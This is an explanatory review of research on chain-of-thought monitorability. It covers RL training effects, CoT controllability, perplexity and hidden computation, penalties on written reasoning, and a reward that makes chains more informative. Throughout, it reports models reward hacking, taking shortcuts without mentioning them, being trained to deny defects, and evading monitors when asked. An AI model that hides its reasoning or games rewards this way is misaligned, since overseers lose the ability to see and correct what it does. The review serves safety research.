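Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, training Qwen3-14B-Base on the same set of maths problems in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning taught it to imitate solutions written by a larger model, and reinforcement learning rewarded it for correct final answers. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60.4% to 85.0% with supervised fine-tuning and to 87.8% with reinforcement learning.

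The researchers then measured how far the hidden states had moved from those of the base model. They reduced the states at each layer to two dimensions, averaged over the layers and took the distance between the averages.

| Training | Maths | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating solutions with long reasoning | 19.2 | 6.7 | 38.2 |
| Imitating solutions without it | 21.4 | 10.9 | 113.7 |
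| Reinforcement learning | 8.5 | 3.5 | 36.9 |

On maths, reinforcement learning moved the hidden states less than half as far as imitation did, yet improved accuracy slightly more. It also changed the model's choice of words less, and mainly affected logical words such as "But" and "So". This fits the idea that reinforcement learning makes more use of what the base model already has.

Huan and colleagues also use these distances to explain why imitation harmed the model on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. The figures don't support this explanation well. On those tasks, imitating long reasoning moved the states about as far as reinforcement learning did (38.2 and 36.9), but average accuracy fell from 45.7% to 21.1% with imitation and rose to 53.2% with reinforcement learning. We can therefore infer little about what the states now compute from how far they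 moved.

The comparison also doesn't test whether maths training makes a model plan more or work out numbers earlier. Kudo and colleagues came closest to testing the latter, and Qwen2.5-Math was only slightly ahead of the general model of the same size.

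## Does further training make reasoning more or less visible?

Reinforcement learning on maths usually rewards only the final answer. A model might therefore write down more of its reasoning because the steps help it reach the answer, or less because it learns to manage without them.

Researchers study the effect of further training by measuring monitorability, which is how well someone reading the chain of thought can tell what the model is doing. In small models, reinforcement learning often raises monitorability at first and then has little further effect. The newest large models are harder to monitor because they need fewer written steps and have more control over what they write. Penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought can teach it to leave things out. A newer method that rewards informative chains of thought has had promising results.

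### An early gain that depends on the data

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tracked two small reasoning models through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The models were Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The training problems covered maths, code, science and instruction following, which requires the model to obey explicit constraints on its answer.

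Most of their tests put a hint in the prompt and had a second model, the monitor, read the chain of thought for signs that the hint had affected the answer. The score multiplies the share of affected answers that the monitor flags by the share of unaffected answers that it doesn't flag. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags everything scores 0. A monitor that decides by coin flip scores 0.25, as does one that catches a quarter of the affected answers with no false alarms.

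The table shows how much the score rose, averaged over both models and over tests of science, code and general knowledge.

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Maths only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

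The method exaggerates the contrast between the columns. The early gain is based on the best score in the first 300 steps, and the later gain is measured from that peak. Because the scores are noisy, picking the best one inflates the early gain and reduces the later one.

The effect of the training data is easier to trust. Xiong and colleagues took models trained on everything except instruction following and gave them 600 more steps on instruction following alone. Qwen3-4B peaked at 0.64 and the smaller model at 0.57, compared with 0.54 and 0.42 without any instruction-following training. The models given the extra steps also trained for longer overall, but the small late gains in the table suggest that longer training alone would not have raised the scores this much.

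Most of the models became steadily better at solving problems, but whether they also became easier to monitor as they improved depended on the model and the subject. Training on science made Qwen3-4B harder to monitor on code. Training only on instruction following made the smaller model's chains of thought more revealing but substantially reduced its ability to solve problems.

### What the monitor may be picking up

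Xiong and colleagues looked inside the models to explain the gain. Models were usually easier to monitor when their choice of words had become more predictable, and when they attended more to the prompt, both while reasoning and while answering. But they were, if anything, harder to monitor when they attended more to the written reasoning while answering.

This raises a doubt about the score, because the hint is in the prompt. A model that attends more to the prompt may mention the hint more often without relying more on its own written steps. Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability" for this reason. They checked by changing the conclusion at the end of a chain and seeing whether the answer changed with it. In Qwen3-4B, the models that did well on the hint tests generally did well on this test too, but this pattern was less consistent in the smaller model.

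Harder problems also gave worse results. The smaller model averaged 0.21 after training on maths problems that it solved in at most half of its attempts, compared with 0.39 after training on easier ones. Both models were also less monitorable on harder test questions. This seems to conflict with the argument by Korbak and colleagues that hard tasks force reasoning into the text, but the tests measure different things. A model may have to write out a long calculation, whereas using a hint takes almost none. A hint is also more useful to a model that can't solve the problem, and the model can use it without writing anything down.

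### Longer chains and larger models

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports the same early gain in much larger models. In two of the company's main training runs, monitorability rose in the first steps of reinforcement learning and then changed little. OpenAI cautions that these are only two runs and that much larger runs could still reduce monitorability.

The study used 13 evaluations. Some added a hint or another influence and tested whether a monitor could detect it. Others used problems with only a few possible methods and asked the monitor which one the model had followed. The rest asked the monitor to predict a property of the output, such as whether a program cheated on its tests. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that read only the model's actions and answers.

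Models became easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. A longer chain gives the model more chances to mention an influence, and the score would have fallen if the extra text had mainly caused false alarms. Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, also helped, and helped more when the monitor could read the reasoning behind the answer. Young similarly found more mentions of hints in chains than in final answers.

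When Xiong and colleagues raised the limit on response length during training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, their smaller model's average score fell from 0.36 to 0.29, although the model became slightly better at solving problems. This does not necessarily conflict with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI varied how long a finished model reasoned, while Xiong and colleagues varied the length limit during training. Training can make a model wordier without making its reasoning more visible, and any given model may still reveal more when it reasons for longer.

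OpenAI also trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by up to about 100 times. A small model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and its chain of thought was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the drawback of choosing the small model a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and one medium-sized model was far from the trend.

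### Why better prediction reduces the need to write

Larger models may reveal less because they can do more in each forward pass. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) linked this ability to perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model gave each token wᵢ after reading the ones before it. A lower perplexity is better. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four tokens each time.

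OpenAI found that base models with lower perplexity can do more reasoning without a chain of thought. Some architecture changes also increase this ability, as extra depth would.

One likely reason is that people often write down results without the working. Suppose a web page states that a bakery made 7 trays of 8 rolls, sold 20 and had 36 left. Unless the model has memorised the page, it can predict "36" reliably only by multiplying and subtracting in its hidden states. Training a model to predict text therefore trains it to do some hidden calculation, even if nobody is trying to reduce its written reasoning.

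draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and the no-CoT capability of the models built on them. The post asks every leading developer to publish this relationship, as OpenAI has done. A correlation between successive models can't show on its own that perplexity is responsible, because developers change the architecture, the data and the later training at the same time. But the bakery example gives a reason to expect some direct effect.

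How well a model solves problems without a written chain of thought is only a proxy for how well its reasoning can be monitored, because a model that no longer needs to write out its steps may still do so.

### How well can a model control its chain?

OpenAI's other proxy is CoT controllability, how well a model can follow instructions about its own chain of thought. A model that can't even keep its reasoning in lowercase letters on request would probably struggle to hide something in it.

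OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, tested 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary problem with an instruction about how to write the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. The leading models followed the instruction 0.1% to 15.4% of the time. They often wrote that they were breaking it and kept doing so, so they had not simply misunderstood.

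Larger models had somewhat more control, and longer reasoning reduced it. Control also fell during reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's score fell to less than a tenth of its starting value over a training run on maths.

Longer chains could explain part of that drop. If a model follows an instruction in 99% of its sentences, and each sentence is independent of the others, it will complete a 100-sentence chain without a mistake 37% of the time and a 500-sentence chain less than 1% of the time. So if training lengthens a model's chains, its measured control will fall even if it follows the instruction just as reliably in each sentence.

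Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compared chains of similar length. Among chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. Astra needs fewer tokens than Sol, so its chains of this length probably come from harder problems. Harder problems should make control more difficult, so this difference is unlikely to explain the rise.

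OpenAI calls the measure a proxy because writing in lowercase is very different from hiding a plan. For Astra, however, the more direct evidence agrees with the proxy. OpenAI reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests where it was explicitly asked to evade monitoring.

### Why did Astra's control rise?

OpenAI attributes Astra's lower monitorability to greater control on simpler tasks and to its ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. The two could be connected, because a model that doesn't need the text as working memory can write however the instruction asks and still solve the problem. On a harder problem, the text also has to hold intermediate results, so the model has less freedom in how it writes. This fits OpenAI's observation that Astra still seems to struggle to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require.

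Capability alone can't explain how much control a model has over its chain of thought. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model, and that weaker Gemini models also have more than OpenAI's. How each company trains its models must matter too.

Reinforcement learning may make models better able to control their chains of thought. OpenAI reported in March that it steeply reduced this controllability, but the company's November study found that it can increase it. Both findings may be right, because the OLMo run in March trained a small model on maths alone. Developers of commercial models also reward them for following instructions, and a model might learn to do so in its chain of thought as well as in its answers. If so, instruction-following data could make chains easier for the model to control, even though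 Xiong and colleagues found that it made them more revealing by default. They did not measure controllability. An experiment that measured both effects during the same training run would show whether this trade-off exists.

Model-generated training data is another possible cause, and OpenAI found that it can also increase controllability. A model that learns from many chains written by other models may come to treat a chain as text whose style it can adjust. Training data may also include discussions of how developers monitor chains of thought.

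The evidence doesn't show how much each of these contributed to Astra's rise. Developers could change their training data or rewards, but if control comes mainly from the model needing fewer written steps, it will be hard to reduce without making the model less capable.

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

In October 2026, Google described the effects of accidentally penalising a model's written reasoning during a training run. The penalty was meant to discourage reward hacking, where a model earns its reward through a shortcut, such as writing a program that passes the tests without solving the problem. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model.

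Cheng quotes results from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, it took 126 at the end and mentioned 80. On this rough estimate from the figures above, the number of unmentioned shortcuts about quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while the number mentioned fell by only about a tenth. The much larger fall in the wording suggests that the model also became less explicit about many of the shortcuts it did mention.

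An example shows why a penalty can have this effect. Suppose a model gets 1 point for passing the tests and loses 0.7 if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt passes half the time, and a shortcut always passes.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.5 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.3 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 1.0 |

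Under the penalty, the model earns more reward for behaving honestly than for taking a shortcut it mentions in its written reasoning, but it earns the most for taking a shortcut without mentioning it. Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of the model's existing behaviors earns the most reward. From the start, Google's model left about one in nine of its shortcuts unmentioned, so training had examples to reinforce. The model didn't need to understand the penalty or intend to hide anything.

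In a comparable Google run, the grader could no longer see the written reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions in the first run. It is less clear that the penalty caused the 26% rise in shortcuts, because models often find more of them during ordinary reinforcement learning.

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that training can make a model's chain of thought less revealing even when the grader sees only the outputs. This can happen in two ways. A model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may start writing harmless-looking reasoning as well. Also, because the answer depends on the reasoning before it, harmless-looking reasoning tends to lead to rewarded answers, so training reinforces both. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) found that even without this pressure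 to look harmless, standard reinforcement learning could increase a model's reward while the model still failed to report many of its shortcuts.

Some accidental grading of chains of thought seems to have done little damage. OpenAI found that it had mistakenly graded the chains of thought of several earlier models, including GPT-5.4 mini, but saw no clear reduction in monitorability. It couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The effect of a penalty probably depends on how strong it is, how often it applies, and whether it targets something the model could easily leave out.

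### Rewarding chains for being informative

If ordinary rewards don't require a chain to reveal anything, a developer could add one that does. Rewarding the model when a monitor reads its chain correctly might teach it to satisfy that particular monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) instead reward chains that make the model's own output easier to predict, which requires no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour.

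The method uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here X is the prompt, Z the chain, O the output, and Y some property of the output that a monitor cares about, such as whether a program cheats. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) splits the information that the chain gives about the output into two parts:

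I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y)

The first term on the right is how much the chain reveals about the property Y beyond what the prompt already shows. The second is how much it reveals about the rest of the output. If the total is zero, both terms are zero and no monitor can learn anything from the chain. But a high total doesn't guarantee that the chain reveals Y, because the chain might describe a program's layout in detail and leave out the cheating. It also doesn't guarantee that a person could understand the chain.

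To estimate the information in practice, Anwar and colleagues have the model write n chains and outputs for the same prompt. The reward for chain i is:

rᵢ = (1/|oᵢ|) [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) Σₖ π(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Here π is the probability the model gives to an output, and |oᵢ| is the output's length in tokens. The reward is high if output i is much more likely after its own chain than after the average chain for that prompt. Suppose two of four chains describe a general program and the other two describe one that only memorises the test answers. If the memorising program has a probability of 0.8 after each chain that describes it and 0.2 after the others, the average is 0.5, and the bracket is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If all four chains contain only a plan to write some code, the program is equally likely after each chain and the reward is zero.

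The training also gives the same reward to the most informative quarter of the chains for each prompt, so the model gains more by improving the vague ones. A separate penalty discourages the model from changing which output follows a given chain. Without it, the model could raise its reward by giving innocuous phrases a private meaning.

### What the new reward achieved

Anwar and colleagues first tried the method on two models they had deliberately trained to produce less informative chains of thought. Qwen2.5-7B had learned to write programs that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, without mentioning this in its chain of thought. GPT-OSS-120B had learned from invented documents to deny product defects and conceal why it did so. The table compares the new reward with one based only on producing longer chains.

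| Test | Model | Misbehaviour | Share a monitor caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating programs | Before | 86.3% | 1.4% |
| | New reward | 26.6% | 37.4% |
| | Length reward | 64.4% | 3.9% |
| Denied defects | Before | 55.6% | 39.5% |
| | New reward | 24.5% | 93.1% |
| | Length reward | 15.8% | 38.8% |

The length reward reduced denials further, but only because the model refused to answer two-thirds of the time. The length reward made little difference to how much misbehaviour the monitor caught, so the benefit of the new reward doesn't come from longer chains. With the new reward, the false alarm rate on the programs stayed low, at 3.9%.

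The misbehaviour fell even though the reward did not target it. On the programming test, this was mostly because the model wrote different chains of thought, of a kind that would have led it to correct programs even before the training. When a chain described a real solution, the model tended to produce that solution. The method therefore changed the model's behaviour as well as what it disclosed. But the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating programs.

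The results for shortened chains are weaker. After Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B to write less, another model gave its chains lower marks for completeness and clarity. On GPQA-Diamond, the new reward recovered 56% of the lost marks and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On AIME, it recovered only 24% of the lost marks and kept 73% of the reduction. Giving up about a quarter of the reduction to recover about a quarter of the lost marks is no better than shortening the chains a little less. A plain length reward was also competitive on AIME, and the paper's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability doesn't hold there.

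The method also helped undamaged models. In one test, a monitor read part of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's chain as it responded to harmful requests, and predicted whether the response would be safe. The method raised the monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe responses, from 64% to 75% on one set of requests and by about 5 percentage points on two others, even though the chains became shorter. There was less evidence that chains became more important to the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, the share of GPT-OSS-120B's chains with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 41.9% to at most 45.5%, which could be due to chance.

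A model could also earn this reward by stating its answer early in the chain, which would make the output easy to predict without revealing how the model got there. Anwar and colleagues deleted the copied answers they could detect, and monitorability hardly fell, so this doesn't explain their results.

A more basic limit for maths is that the reward can only improve chains when the output depends on them. If a model answers the bakery problem with "9" whatever it writes first, that output is equally likely after every chain, and the reward is close to zero for all of them. Training then can't favour a chain that describes the real calculation over one the model added afterwards. As models get better at solving problems without a chain of thought, the output will depend on the chain in fewer cases. Anwar and colleagues say more work is needed on this, and on whether the gains last through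 further training.
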